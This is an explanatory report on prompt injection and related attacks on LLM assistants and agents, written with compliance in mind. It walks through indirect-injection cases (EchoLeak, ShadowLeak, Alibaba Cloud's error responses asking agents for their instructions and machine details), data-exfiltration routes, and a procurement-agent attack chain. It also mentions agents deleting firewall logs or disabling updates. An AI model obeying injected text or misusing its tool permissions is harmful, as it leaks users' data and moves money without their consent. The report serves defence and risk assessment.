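# Prompt injection and other attacks on systems built on language models, and what they mean for compliance

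## Why can a system built on a language model be attacked through text?

Prompt injection is a weakness of software built on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It occurs when text that the developer meant the model to treat as material to work on or as an ordinary request makes the model act against the developer's or user's intent. The attacker needs no password or conventional malicious code. A sentence in an email, web page or file can be enough if the system reads it. When chatbots only produced text for their users, the damage was mostly embarrassment. Companies have since connected language models to mailboxes, file stores, code and payment systems, where a model that acts on an attacker's text can send out data or move money.

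### One sequence of text

For example, recruitment software can be built around a language model, usually one that another company has trained. The software's developer adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, which might tell the model to score applications against the requirements of a job. A recruiter asks for, say, a shortlist of the accountants who applied this week. The software then fetches documents relevant to the request, here the job description and the candidates' CVs, in a step called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many systems also keep a memory, meaning notes from earlier sessions. The model can call functions, known as tools, to do things such as search the applicant database or send an invitation.

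An agent is a system in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's working cycle into six steps. The agent receives the developer's and user's prompts, retrieves documents if it has a store of them, and reasons about what to do next, though some agents skip this reasoning. It then writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call. The result comes back as text, and the cycle starts again with that text added to everything before it.

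All of this ends up in the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads before each response. A conventional program receives different inputs through separate channels, whereas an agent receives them all through the context window, even though they deserve very different degrees of trust. Wang and colleagues class developer and user prompts as trusted and the results of tool calls as untrusted, because the agent does not fully control the environment those results come from. Retrieved documents and training data fall in between, because most researchers treat them as safe but some study attacks that start there.

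Developers label each part of a model's input as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and training is supposed to make the model give each source its proper authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels, along with delimiters and written warnings, as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. One reason is that models infer a passage's source more from how it sounds than from its label, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

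### Instructions, data and the comparison with databases

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives a clear, short account of the problem. It was posted on 8 December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject. His example is a recruiter's system like the one above. The developer instructs the model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, and the CV is the data. One candidate has added hidden text to the CV directing the system to approve it for interview. If the model acts on that text, it treats the candidate's data as an instruction, even though the candidate never had an account on the recruiter's system.

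Anyone who has secured websites will recognise this problem from SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and in an SQL injection attack, someone types text into a web form that the database then executes as a command. This works when a programmer has built the command by pasting the visitor's input into a string of text. Parameterised queries prevent the attack. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command, whatever characters it contains.

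David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix must exist. A database engine executes commands, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. A similar difference underlies cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in somebody else's browser, and the buffer overflow, in which oversized input spills into memory that the processor executes. The fix in each case enforces a distinction between instructions and data that the system already makes. A language model does not make that distinction. It repeatedly computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is most likely to come next, given the whole sequence so far, and adds it to the sequence. The developer's instruction and the candidate's hidden line affect the result through the same calculation. Training a model to put instructions first, highlighting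 the data for it and scanning for suspicious text all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

Simon Willison, the software developer who named the problem, wanted a way to keep instructions separate from data. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wished for an interface with one field for instructions and others for blocks of data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already took instruction and input separately, and that text in the input field could still take over the model. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel still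 described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) offers a three-part proof that, under stated conditions, prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented. The proof concerns a modest requirement, that if two pieces of untrusted text mean the same thing, the model should make the same control decisions (whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory) for both, however the text is spelled or encoded.

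A system built on a language model can be attacked through text for three reasons. First, the model turns every token into a list of numbers, and the same token starts out as the same list whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. If trusted and untrusted passages are equally common, even an ideal detector that uses these numbers to tell them apart has an error rate of at least ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two populations of numbers differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.9, the best possible detector is still wrong 5% of the time. Second, the model's attention mechanism computes each internal state as a weighted sum over the positions in the sequence, which carries untrusted text into the states that determine control decisions. Third, the same message can be encoded in an unlimited number of ways, and a finite amount of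 training cannot guarantee correct behaviour on all of them.

The theorem is narrower than its title. Raw tokens clearly overlap, since "the" and "you" appear in both instructions and CVs. But Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the two populations also overlap in the deeper states, where the model has already taken account of position and labels. The theorem also gives no failure rate. It rules out only perfection, so it would hold even for a system that failed once in a billion attempts. And it exempts designs that enforce separation by construction, namely those that use separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, those whose attention structurally blocks the path from one to the other, and those in which a mechanism outside the model makes the decisions about tools. The impossibility therefore applies to the way companies now build these systems, and a different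 design could avoid it.

Pant and colleagues also compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a different flaw from the one David C warns against using as a comparison. Buffer overflows exist because computers keep code and data in the same memory. Researchers described that weakness in the 1970s, and containing it took about three decades of partial measures in hardware, operating systems and programming languages. David C counts buffer overflows among the flaws that, unlike prompt injection, can be properly fixed. They all agree that a proper fix means keeping instructions and data separate, with the separation enforced by something other than the component that confuses them, and they differ mainly on how reassuring the history of buffer overflows is.

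Even a clean separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can still do harm through the values an agent passes to its tools, even if the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, an agent that copies a false account number from an invoice into a payment does what the fraudster wanted, although the invoice contains no command.

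### The confused deputy

David C proposes the older idea of a "confused deputy" as a better guide than injection. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. The candidate in the example cannot write to the interview calendar, but the recruitment system can, and the hidden text tricks it into using that access for the candidate. The system is vulnerable because it has privileges and can be tricked into misusing them. A model with no tools and no private data is about as easy to trick, but an attacker gains little by doing so.

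Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority is behind each request. A language model cannot reliably make that check, because the request and the text that prompted it are parts of one sequence. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". His rule for estimating the damage is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. For the recruitment system, the damage might extend beyond one undeserved interview to every applicant's file and the company's outgoing mail.

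### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Preamble, an AI safety start-up, privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before it had that name, and made the report public that September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits the report to Jon Cefalu and the first public demonstration to Riley Goodside, who posted examples on Twitter in September. Willison wrote about those examples on 12 September and proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. In a second post four days later, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison admitted to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

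A public case of **direct injection**, in which the attacker types into the system, occurred the same week. Remoteli.io, a site listing remote jobs, ran a Twitter bot on OpenAI's GPT-3 that replied to posts about remote work. Users were only meant to supply a topic for its replies, but according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they found that they could make it repeat ridiculous and embarrassing phrases. Hundreds joined in, and the bot shut down.

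In **indirect injection**, an attacker with no direct access to the system puts the text in content that the system reads, such as an email, web page or file. The CV is an example. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and made the first systematic study of it. They observed that everyone had until then assumed that the person attacking the model was the person prompting it. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. An attacker could place hostile text on a public page for a search to retrieve, send it by email, or persuade a user to paste it in. The possible consequences included data theft, fraud, false summaries, loss of service and messages that spread themselves from one mailbox to the next. The demonstrations showed that such attacks could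 work but did not measure how often.

A **jailbreak** is an attempt by a model's user to make it produce what its safety training forbids. Greshake and colleagues describe how, soon after ChatGPT's release, users put forbidden requests in fictional scenarios to get round its filters. Someone who obtains instructions for making a drug this way has bypassed the supplier's restrictions without involving a third party's mailbox.

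Usage varies, so the terms may overlap in incident reports. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if the text impersonates a more privileged source. The best-known industry list uses a wider definition, given below, that can include cases with no attacker. The practical difference is whether the user is the attacker or the victim. A company can suspend a jailbreaker's account, but checks on who may use the system do nothing to stop an indirect attack, because the user is properly logged in and asking for something harmless. Research has moved towards indirect attacks. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 concern indirect injection, including most of those on agents, and 17 concern direct injection.

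### The categories of the OWASP lists

Many companies classify their risks using lists from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, and few use academic taxonomies. OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose guidance has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers commonly treat it as a baseline. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August 2026. Practitioners' votes count for three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one quarter, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing. Prompt injection ranks first for the third edition in a row, although it would not make the top ten on incident counts alone.

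The table follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP. The descriptions draw on that article, Respan, and Coker's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The last column relates each category to the attacks described above.

| 2026 category | What it covers | Relation to attacks through text |
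|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Input from a legitimate user or an attacker that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Direct and indirect injection; wide enough to take in jailbreaks |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data leaving through an unauthorised channel, including logs and tool calls | A frequent aim of injection, but also happens by accident |
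| 3. Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | Decides how much a confused deputy can do |
| 4. Supply chain | Tampered or substituted models, training data and add-on components | Another way in, before the system runs |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Corrupted data in training, tuning or retrieval, sometimes dormant until a trigger appears | Can plant behaviour that a later text sets off |
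| 6. Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that causes outages, large bills or copying of the model | Needs only requests, not a hijacked model |
| 7. Misinformation | False or unsupported output that people or programs act on | Often has no attacker; injection can also cause it |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and internal policy text | A common result of direct injection, and useful for planning more |
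| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects documents for the model | Can work with documents that contain no instructions |
| 10. Improper output handling | Passing model output unchecked to a browser, database or other program | Turns a successful injection into an older kind of attack |

The first category is therefore a cause, several of the others are consequences, and excessive agency determines how bad they get. A single incident can belong in four rows. The numbers also change between editions. Excessive agency was LLM06 in the 2025 list, but LLM06 now means unbounded consumption, so someone who later reads a test report that cites a number without a year may look up the wrong risk.

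OWASP released a separate list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, ties most of its entries to known incidents. The first entry is goal hijack, which is close to what indirect injection does to an agent. Tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and unexpected code execution may follow, and poisoned memory lets an attack outlast the session in which it began. The entries on the agentic supply chain, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures cover harm that enters or spreads through connected systems. The remaining two are the exploitation of people's trust in an agent and the rogue agent, which acts against its owners' wishes with no outsider involved. Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the agent list and the August list. Respan reports that OWASP applies the August list when the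 model is a component of an application, and the agent list once the model has tools, a memory and effects further downstream.

### Why the flaw is awkward for compliance

A compliance programme is the set of policies, responsibilities, controls, tests and records that an organisation uses to follow the laws, contracts and standards that bind it, and to show others that it does. Much of this work assumes that weaknesses can be fixed. A scan finds a flaw, the supplier issues a patch, an engineer installs it before the deadline and an auditor closes the finding. SQL injection suits this routine because a reviewer can check whether the code uses parameterised queries. But David C recalls that researchers described it in the 1990s, that attacks peaked around 2010, and that a decade of breaches went by before safer defaults made it rare. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course,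 but without a complete fix at the end.

A reviewer has nothing equivalent to look for in a system built on a language model. A good test result shows that the system withstood the attacks in the test, but the next attacker can phrase things differently. David C therefore tells security teams and the people who own the risk to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are in place and that someone must accept, insure or avoid. He adds that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, similarly advises companies to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled. This is awkward to write into a policy that records other risks as resolved. Someone with the authority has to decide how much risk is tolerable for a particular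 use and record why.

A company that buys a product still has to make that decision itself. Mick McNeil, chief executive of the agent company Deliverance AI, told Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." McNeil has a commercial interest in who is held responsible, since a supplier that promises less is liable for less. But David C, who has nothing to sell, similarly warns buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can stop prompt injection.

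## How does an email or web page make an assistant leak data?

An outsider who tricks a model with hidden text can steal data only if the data can leave the system, which depends on what the company has connected to the model. Moving data out of a system to someone who is not entitled to it is usually called exfiltration. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together make it possible: the assistant can read private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside world.

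### Three conditions for theft

The recruitment system described above meets all three conditions. It holds every applicant's file, reads CVs that strangers have written, and can send invitations by email. A line hidden in one CV could direct it to put other applicants' details in an outgoing message.

Removing any one condition prevents the leak. If the system can open only the CV it is scoring, the hidden line may still mislead it, but the only data it can reach is what the attacker sent in. If it reads only documents from the company's own staff, an outsider has nowhere to put the line. If it can only show its results to the recruiter, the model may still gather the other applicants' details, but the recruiter was already allowed to see them.

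In each case the protection comes from permissions and ordinary software, which engineers can inspect, rather than from a model that is harder to trick. Willison has less faith in filters for hostile text, and he distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks because that rate is unacceptable in web security.

The three conditions are hard to keep apart because people connect an assistant to their private data to make it useful. A mailbox meets two of them, since it holds confidential messages and anyone can write to it, and an assistant that can also reply meets the third. Willison's other example is the official connector between agents and GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes, so it met all three conditions by itself.

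That connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to agents. Willison objects that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers. One tool may supply the private data, another the outside text, and a third a way to send the data out. Each tool may be reasonable by itself, but none of the makers can protect a user from the combination.

Of the conditions for a leak, companies most easily overlook a way for data to get out. Email is the obvious route, but Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, because the request can carry data. Loading an image makes such a request, and so does following a link that the assistant has offered. An assistant that nobody has authorised to send anything may therefore still leak data through the program that displays its answers.

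Willison lists 14 products and features that had this weakness between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q, and three more from the weeks before his June 2025 post. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This kind of fix prevents data theft, but it doesn't stop an attacker from deleting files or making a payment, because neither requires sending data out.

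### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, such as Outlook and Teams. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The flaw let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, according to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

The attacker could obtain whatever Copilot could read, which TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists as emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents. Copilot worked within the permissions of the employee using it (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), so the possible loss was larger for a finance director than for a trainee. The attacker could not question Copilot directly and needed no account, only the ability to email an employee.

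Most email attacks depend on the recipient opening an attachment or clicking a link, but EchoLeak required neither. When an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot searched for relevant material, and the results could include the attacker's email even if the employee had never opened it. The program that displayed the answer then automatically contacted an outside address, and that request carried the data. Microsoft had safeguards against injected instructions, links and unapproved destinations, but the researchers found ways past all of them. EchoLeak is usually described as "zero-click", which means that the victim did nothing beyond ordinary work, though that work had to include using Copilot.

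*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. It too began with an email and made Copilot retrieve sensitive information from the inbox, but the data left only if the user clicked a link in the answer. A wary employee could have stopped that attack but not EchoLeak, which required no click. Other recent flaws fall between the two in how much the user has to do. *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported a flaw in Amazon's coding agent that took effect once a user had opened a project containing hostile content and sent the agent a message.

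Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft made partial repairs in April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Customers had no warning, so for about four months a company could unknowingly be exposed to a flaw that Microsoft already knew about. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* tags the affected service as one that runs only on the supplier's servers. Customers had no patch to install, so a routine that tracks whether engineers have installed patches does not cover flaws like this one.

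Microsoft's changes reportedly included removing some kinds of links and images from incoming outside content and letting customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Removing links and images makes it harder for data to leave. Restricting outside messages reduces Copilot's exposure to text from strangers, but it may then miss a relevant email from a client. Neither change limits what Copilot can read inside the company, and companies buy Copilot for that access.

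Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the standard scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports both scores and notes that the two records agree on the main facts, namely that an attacker could reach the flaw over a network without any privileges or user action.

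A company that searches official catalogues for such flaws may also miss them. INCIBE classes EchoLeak as command injection, an older category in the same family as SQL injection. Microsoft titled its EchoLeak advisory "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", which names the consequence but not the cause. Microsoft gave the same title to a May 2026 advisory on a separate flaw.

No one is known to have used EchoLeak to steal data. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence of malicious use when the flaw became public, and Microsoft reported none against its customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but the people who took the data were researchers testing it. The claim that it was the first is also doubtful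 because Willison's examples go back to 2023, unless the claim applies only to attacks that need no click.

### Alibaba Cloud's error responses

With EchoLeak, the hostile text would have come from a stranger, but in December 2026 customers of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider, received such text from the company itself. Alibaba Cloud supplies a command-line tool for managing rented servers, storage and databases, and some customers let AI agents run it. On 1 December a developer posting as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that, after about an hour of normal use, some calls had begun to return instructions written for the agent instead of the usual answer.

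The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the response was a 7,153-byte block of English text. It asked the agent to send back the login name, the email address attached to code changes, the machine's public internet address and, where relevant, the cloud provider, region and server. It also asked for information about the agent and its work, including its name and model, the address of the code repository, its task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use. The agent would have had to open local settings to find some of these details. The developer pointed out that the queries, which concerned things like servers and billing, needed none of this information.

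Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* that the request for instructions and tools came close to asking for the system prompt, the kind of leak OWASP calls hidden context exposure. The response also pressured the agent by warning that the service would reject its request and promising access if it complied.

Alibaba Cloud responded on 2 December through its customer service account on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It said that a user's high-frequency calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse policy, which blocked the calls and returned a prompt asking about the environment in which the task was running. The company said this was meant to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the details only for security. It said that in future it would take such measures only when it had conclusive evidence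 of malicious use, and that "countermeasure information will no longer be returned ..."

The statement settles where the text came from. The developer's tests had already pointed to Alibaba Cloud, because the connection carried a valid certificate for its domain. But the tests were run on one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result. The statement is less complete in explaining the cause. The company blamed the number of requests, but in the developer's tests a single request was enough if it identified itself as coming from the official tool. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace, but nobody has confirmed that.

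According to Cornelißen, the security researcher James Kettle had published the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began. Kettle had received it while using an AI tool to test a different target that had invited researchers to look for flaws. Nobody has established a connection between the two incidents. By 7 December, Alibaba Cloud had published no security advisory and had not confirmed that its promised change was in place.

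It is also unknown whether any agent complied. The developer supplied none of the information and never contacted the return address. The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had sent the data, and the company has not said whether it received any.

A cloud provider can legitimately want to know which of its callers are programs, in order to prevent abuse, but it has more open ways to find out. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *AI Mode* describes a feature that labels agents' requests to help with troubleshooting and call statistics. The feature requires version 3.5.0 of the tool, and the developer was using version 3.3.4. A customer can read about the label and switch it off, so it would not catch anyone determined to hide. The December response gave the customer no such choice. It asked the agent, which might have handed over the details without its user noticing.

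Alibaba Cloud almost certainly knew about the problem. In marketing for a product that filters prompts, it warns that any AI application that reads untrusted text and holds sensitive permissions is exposed to prompt injection. Few customers would have thought of their cloud provider's error messages as untrusted text, but a contract with the provider does not make it safe for an agent to follow instructions in those messages.

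### Why ordinary monitoring may miss a leak

Many companies use data-loss prevention software to check outgoing mail, uploads and web traffic for confidential material. They also keep access logs that can reveal unusual behaviour. These controls work best against an intruder with a stolen password or an employee who copies files to a private account. They are less effective against an assistant acting on an attacker's text, because its activity looks much more normal.

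Copilot is authorised to search an employee's mail and files, so a log of EchoLeak would have shown an employee's assistant reading documents that the employee was allowed to open. The email that started the attack contained no malicious program for a scanner to find. The data then left through software that the company had installed or approved, and such software routinely makes outside connections.

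Checking where an agent sends data helps only if the destination is unfamiliar. Companies often restrict an agent to a list of approved domains, and an agent that manages Alibaba Cloud servers needs access to Alibaba Cloud. The return address in the December response was on the same Alibaba domain, so, as Cornelißen points out, a rule that allowed the provider's whole domain would have let the data through.

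Sometimes the request that leaks the data never passes through the company's network. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, affected users who had connected the agent to Gmail. A crafted email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive information and send it to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from the provider's side, so there might be no trace of it in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on the company's computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

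A company has a better chance of finding a leak in the agent's own records. If a company's agents use cloud tools, Cornelißen advises searching transcripts, command histories and network logs from late November onwards for signs of Alibaba Cloud's response. If there are any, the next step is to check whether the agent then read local settings or sent something to the return address. Unlike a network log alone, a transcript can connect the text an agent read with what it did next.

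### Demonstrated flaws and known thefts

A demonstrated flaw is one that someone has shown, usually in a controlled test, could let data out, while a known theft requires evidence that a real victim's data reached someone not entitled to it. News reports often confuse the two, and severity scores add to the confusion. EchoLeak's score of 9.3 measures how easy an attack would be and how much harm it could do, regardless of whether any data was stolen.

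| Case | Private data within reach | Outside content | Way out | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Mail, files, chats and documents open to the employee | An email | An automatic request by the program displaying the answer | Researchers demonstrated it; Microsoft knew of no exploitation |
| ShadowLeak | The user's Gmail inbox | An email | A web request from the provider's side | Researchers demonstrated it; no evidence of a public campaign against victims |
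| Alibaba Cloud | Local settings and the agent's instructions | A supplier's error response | A request to the supplier's own domain | The supplier admitted sending the text; no evidence that an agent complied |

In the Alibaba Cloud case, unlike the other two, a real customer received the text during ordinary work, but no theft is known to have occurred. Whether an incident is a known theft can decide whether a company has anything to report to a regulator or to the people whose data it holds.

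A report of "no known exploitation" is only as reliable as the search behind it. Microsoft runs Copilot and was better placed than anyone to look for misuse of EchoLeak, but it also had an interest in finding none. Victims would have had little to report, since Reddy and Gujral note that a user would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. Alibaba Cloud may be able to check easily whether any agent replied, because the return address was on its own domain and its records should show any replies. Until it publishes what it finds, customers have to rely on their own logs, if they kept any.

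## What can an attacker make an agent do with its tools?

An attacker who cannot get data out of a system can still do harm by getting its agent to call tools it already has, for example to approve a payment, change a contract or delete files.

Security specialists call it tool misuse when an attacker gets an agent to use its tools for the attacker's purposes. The agent has permission for each call, and the tools work as their makers intended. For example, the recruitment system's calendar books an interview in the same way whether a recruiter chose the candidate or the agent followed an instruction hidden in a CV.

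### Functions, permissions and freedom to act

The harm an attacker can do through an agent's tools depends on what OWASP calls excessive agency, which has three causes: too many functions, too many permissions, and too much freedom to act without approval.

An agent has too many functions if it has tools that its task does not require. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) gives the example of the debugging tools in Anthropic's browser extension. One reads network requests, which can contain login tokens, and another runs scripts in the current page. An attacker who takes over the agent can use both, even if the user only wanted an inbox summarised, which requires neither.

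A tool can also be necessary but have permissions that are too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries jointly published in May 2026, describes this problem. Its examples include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

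An agent with too much freedom to act can do something consequential before anyone has agreed to it. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any part of a computer's file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also to clean up the firewall logs, which record network traffic and may contain evidence. The agent does both, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. The causes overlap here, because the agent could change logs when it only needed to change programs, and nobody had to confirm the deletion.

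Excessive agency can cause harm even without an attacker. The agencies warn that an agent meant to keep a server running might disable security updates because they require restarts. An attacker makes such harm more likely and can choose its target.

Each cause has its own remedy. A company can remove a tool, narrow the account the tool uses, or require a person's approval. Unlike removing a tool, requiring approval depends on the person paying attention. Borah, who works for a company that sells security for agents, argues that people who receive enough approval requests eventually switch to a mode without them. In one test Borah describes, an agent visited a site that was not in the plan the user had approved. Sotiropoulos and colleagues add that an agent's confident, polished explanation can persuade a person to approve something harmful.

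Approval can also cover more than the user realises. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in software behind Amazon's coding assistant that could let a malicious project run commands automatically when a user opened it. The user first had to confirm that they trusted the project, but that is a much vaguer decision than approving a particular command.

### The procurement agent

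In the agencies' most useful example, an invented organisation makes ordinary decisions about an agent that approves purchases and corresponds with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, without setting off an alert, gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments.

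An attacker can use a minor tool to reach an agent's payment rights. Suppose a tool only looks up exchange rates, and the organisation considers it low-risk because it has no access to the bank. Its results still go into the agent's context window, and the agencies warn that a tool can send instructions back to the model this way. If the agent follows those instructions, it uses its own rights, not the tool's. The risk of connecting a tool therefore depends on what the agent reading its output can do, which a review of the tool alone would miss.

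The table sets out the chain of events, with some details added for illustration.

| Step | What the attacker gains | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker takes over a minor tool | A way to put requests to the agent | The agent accepts the tool's output as part of its work |
| The agent acts on a request | The use of rights that the tool never had | One agent has access to email, contracts and finance |
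| The agent alters a contract | Terms that appear to justify a false payment | The agent can edit contracts as well as read them |
| The agent approves the payment | Money | The agent can approve payments, not just prepare them, and no person has to agree |
| Other agents rely on the result | No objection from the rest of the system | They trust the procurement agent without checking |
| The logs record an authorised approval | Time before anyone investigates | Each action carries the agent's genuine identity |

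Removing almost any of these permissions would have limited the damage. If the agent could read contracts but not edit them, the false payment would conflict with the contract, and someone comparing the two could notice. If it could prepare payments but not approve them, the attacker would also have to deceive a person. Giving a procurement agent this much power also goes against the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

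More frequent permission checks would stop only some of these attacks. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on authorisation decisions that the system made at start-up. An attacker who has taken over a scheduling component uses those old decisions to reach account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check before each call would stop the use of an outdated permission. It would not stop the procurement agent's false payment if it covered only whether the agent may make payments, because that permission is current. The system also has to check the particular payment, including the amount and the recipient.

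The logs in the procurement case look legitimate because they are accurate. The agent did approve the payment, and it was authorised to. But the logs don't show that an attacker caused the approval. An auditor who checked this payment would find an authorised approver and a matching contract. Monitoring software may not flag the payment either, just as it may not flag a leak.

### Two compromised coding assistants

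Coding assistants can run commands on a programmer's computer, so an attacker who controls one may be able to do whatever the programmer can. In two incidents in 2025 and 2026, altered versions of such assistants reached users through the normal channels, and both makers have published accounts.

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In July 2025 an outsider added malicious code to version 1.84.0 of its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the build system had inappropriate permissions. The outsider used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the code was automatically included in a release.

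The added code ran when a user started the extension and was meant to call the assistant's command-line version, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025). A syntax error made the call fail. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had changed no services or customer environments. Everyone who installed version 1.84.0 was exposed, but AWS's bulletin does not include the number of people affected or the instructions the code would have sent to the assistant.

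The attack caused no confirmed harm because of the attacker's mistake. INCIBE lists the flaw as medium severity, with a score of 5.1 out of 10, but the entry describes code that could not work. A corrected version would have been much more dangerous. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use Amazon Q as their example of agents using legitimate tools destructively, but according to AWS, the call to the assistant failed, so the assistant did not misuse any tools.

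AWS also changed its description within two days. On 23 July it wrote that someone had attempted a "potentially unapproved code modification" and that the issue had not affected any end users. By 25 July AWS had acknowledged in the bulletin that the malicious code had gone out with the extension, and had told customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0. A security team that read only the first description might have closed the matter with the code still on its computers.

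The other case began with an agent that had too many functions. Cline is a coding assistant whose makers used Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that from 21 December 2025 any GitHub user could file a report and have Claude analyse it, and that Claude could run commands while doing so. An attacker could make Claude run code by putting instructions in a report. Claude had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared some infrastructure with the process that published new releases, which gave an attacker a route to the publishing credentials.

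The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did not deal with it until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes. It next tried to replace the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry from which programmers install software. The management page showed no active tokens, so Cline believed it had finished.

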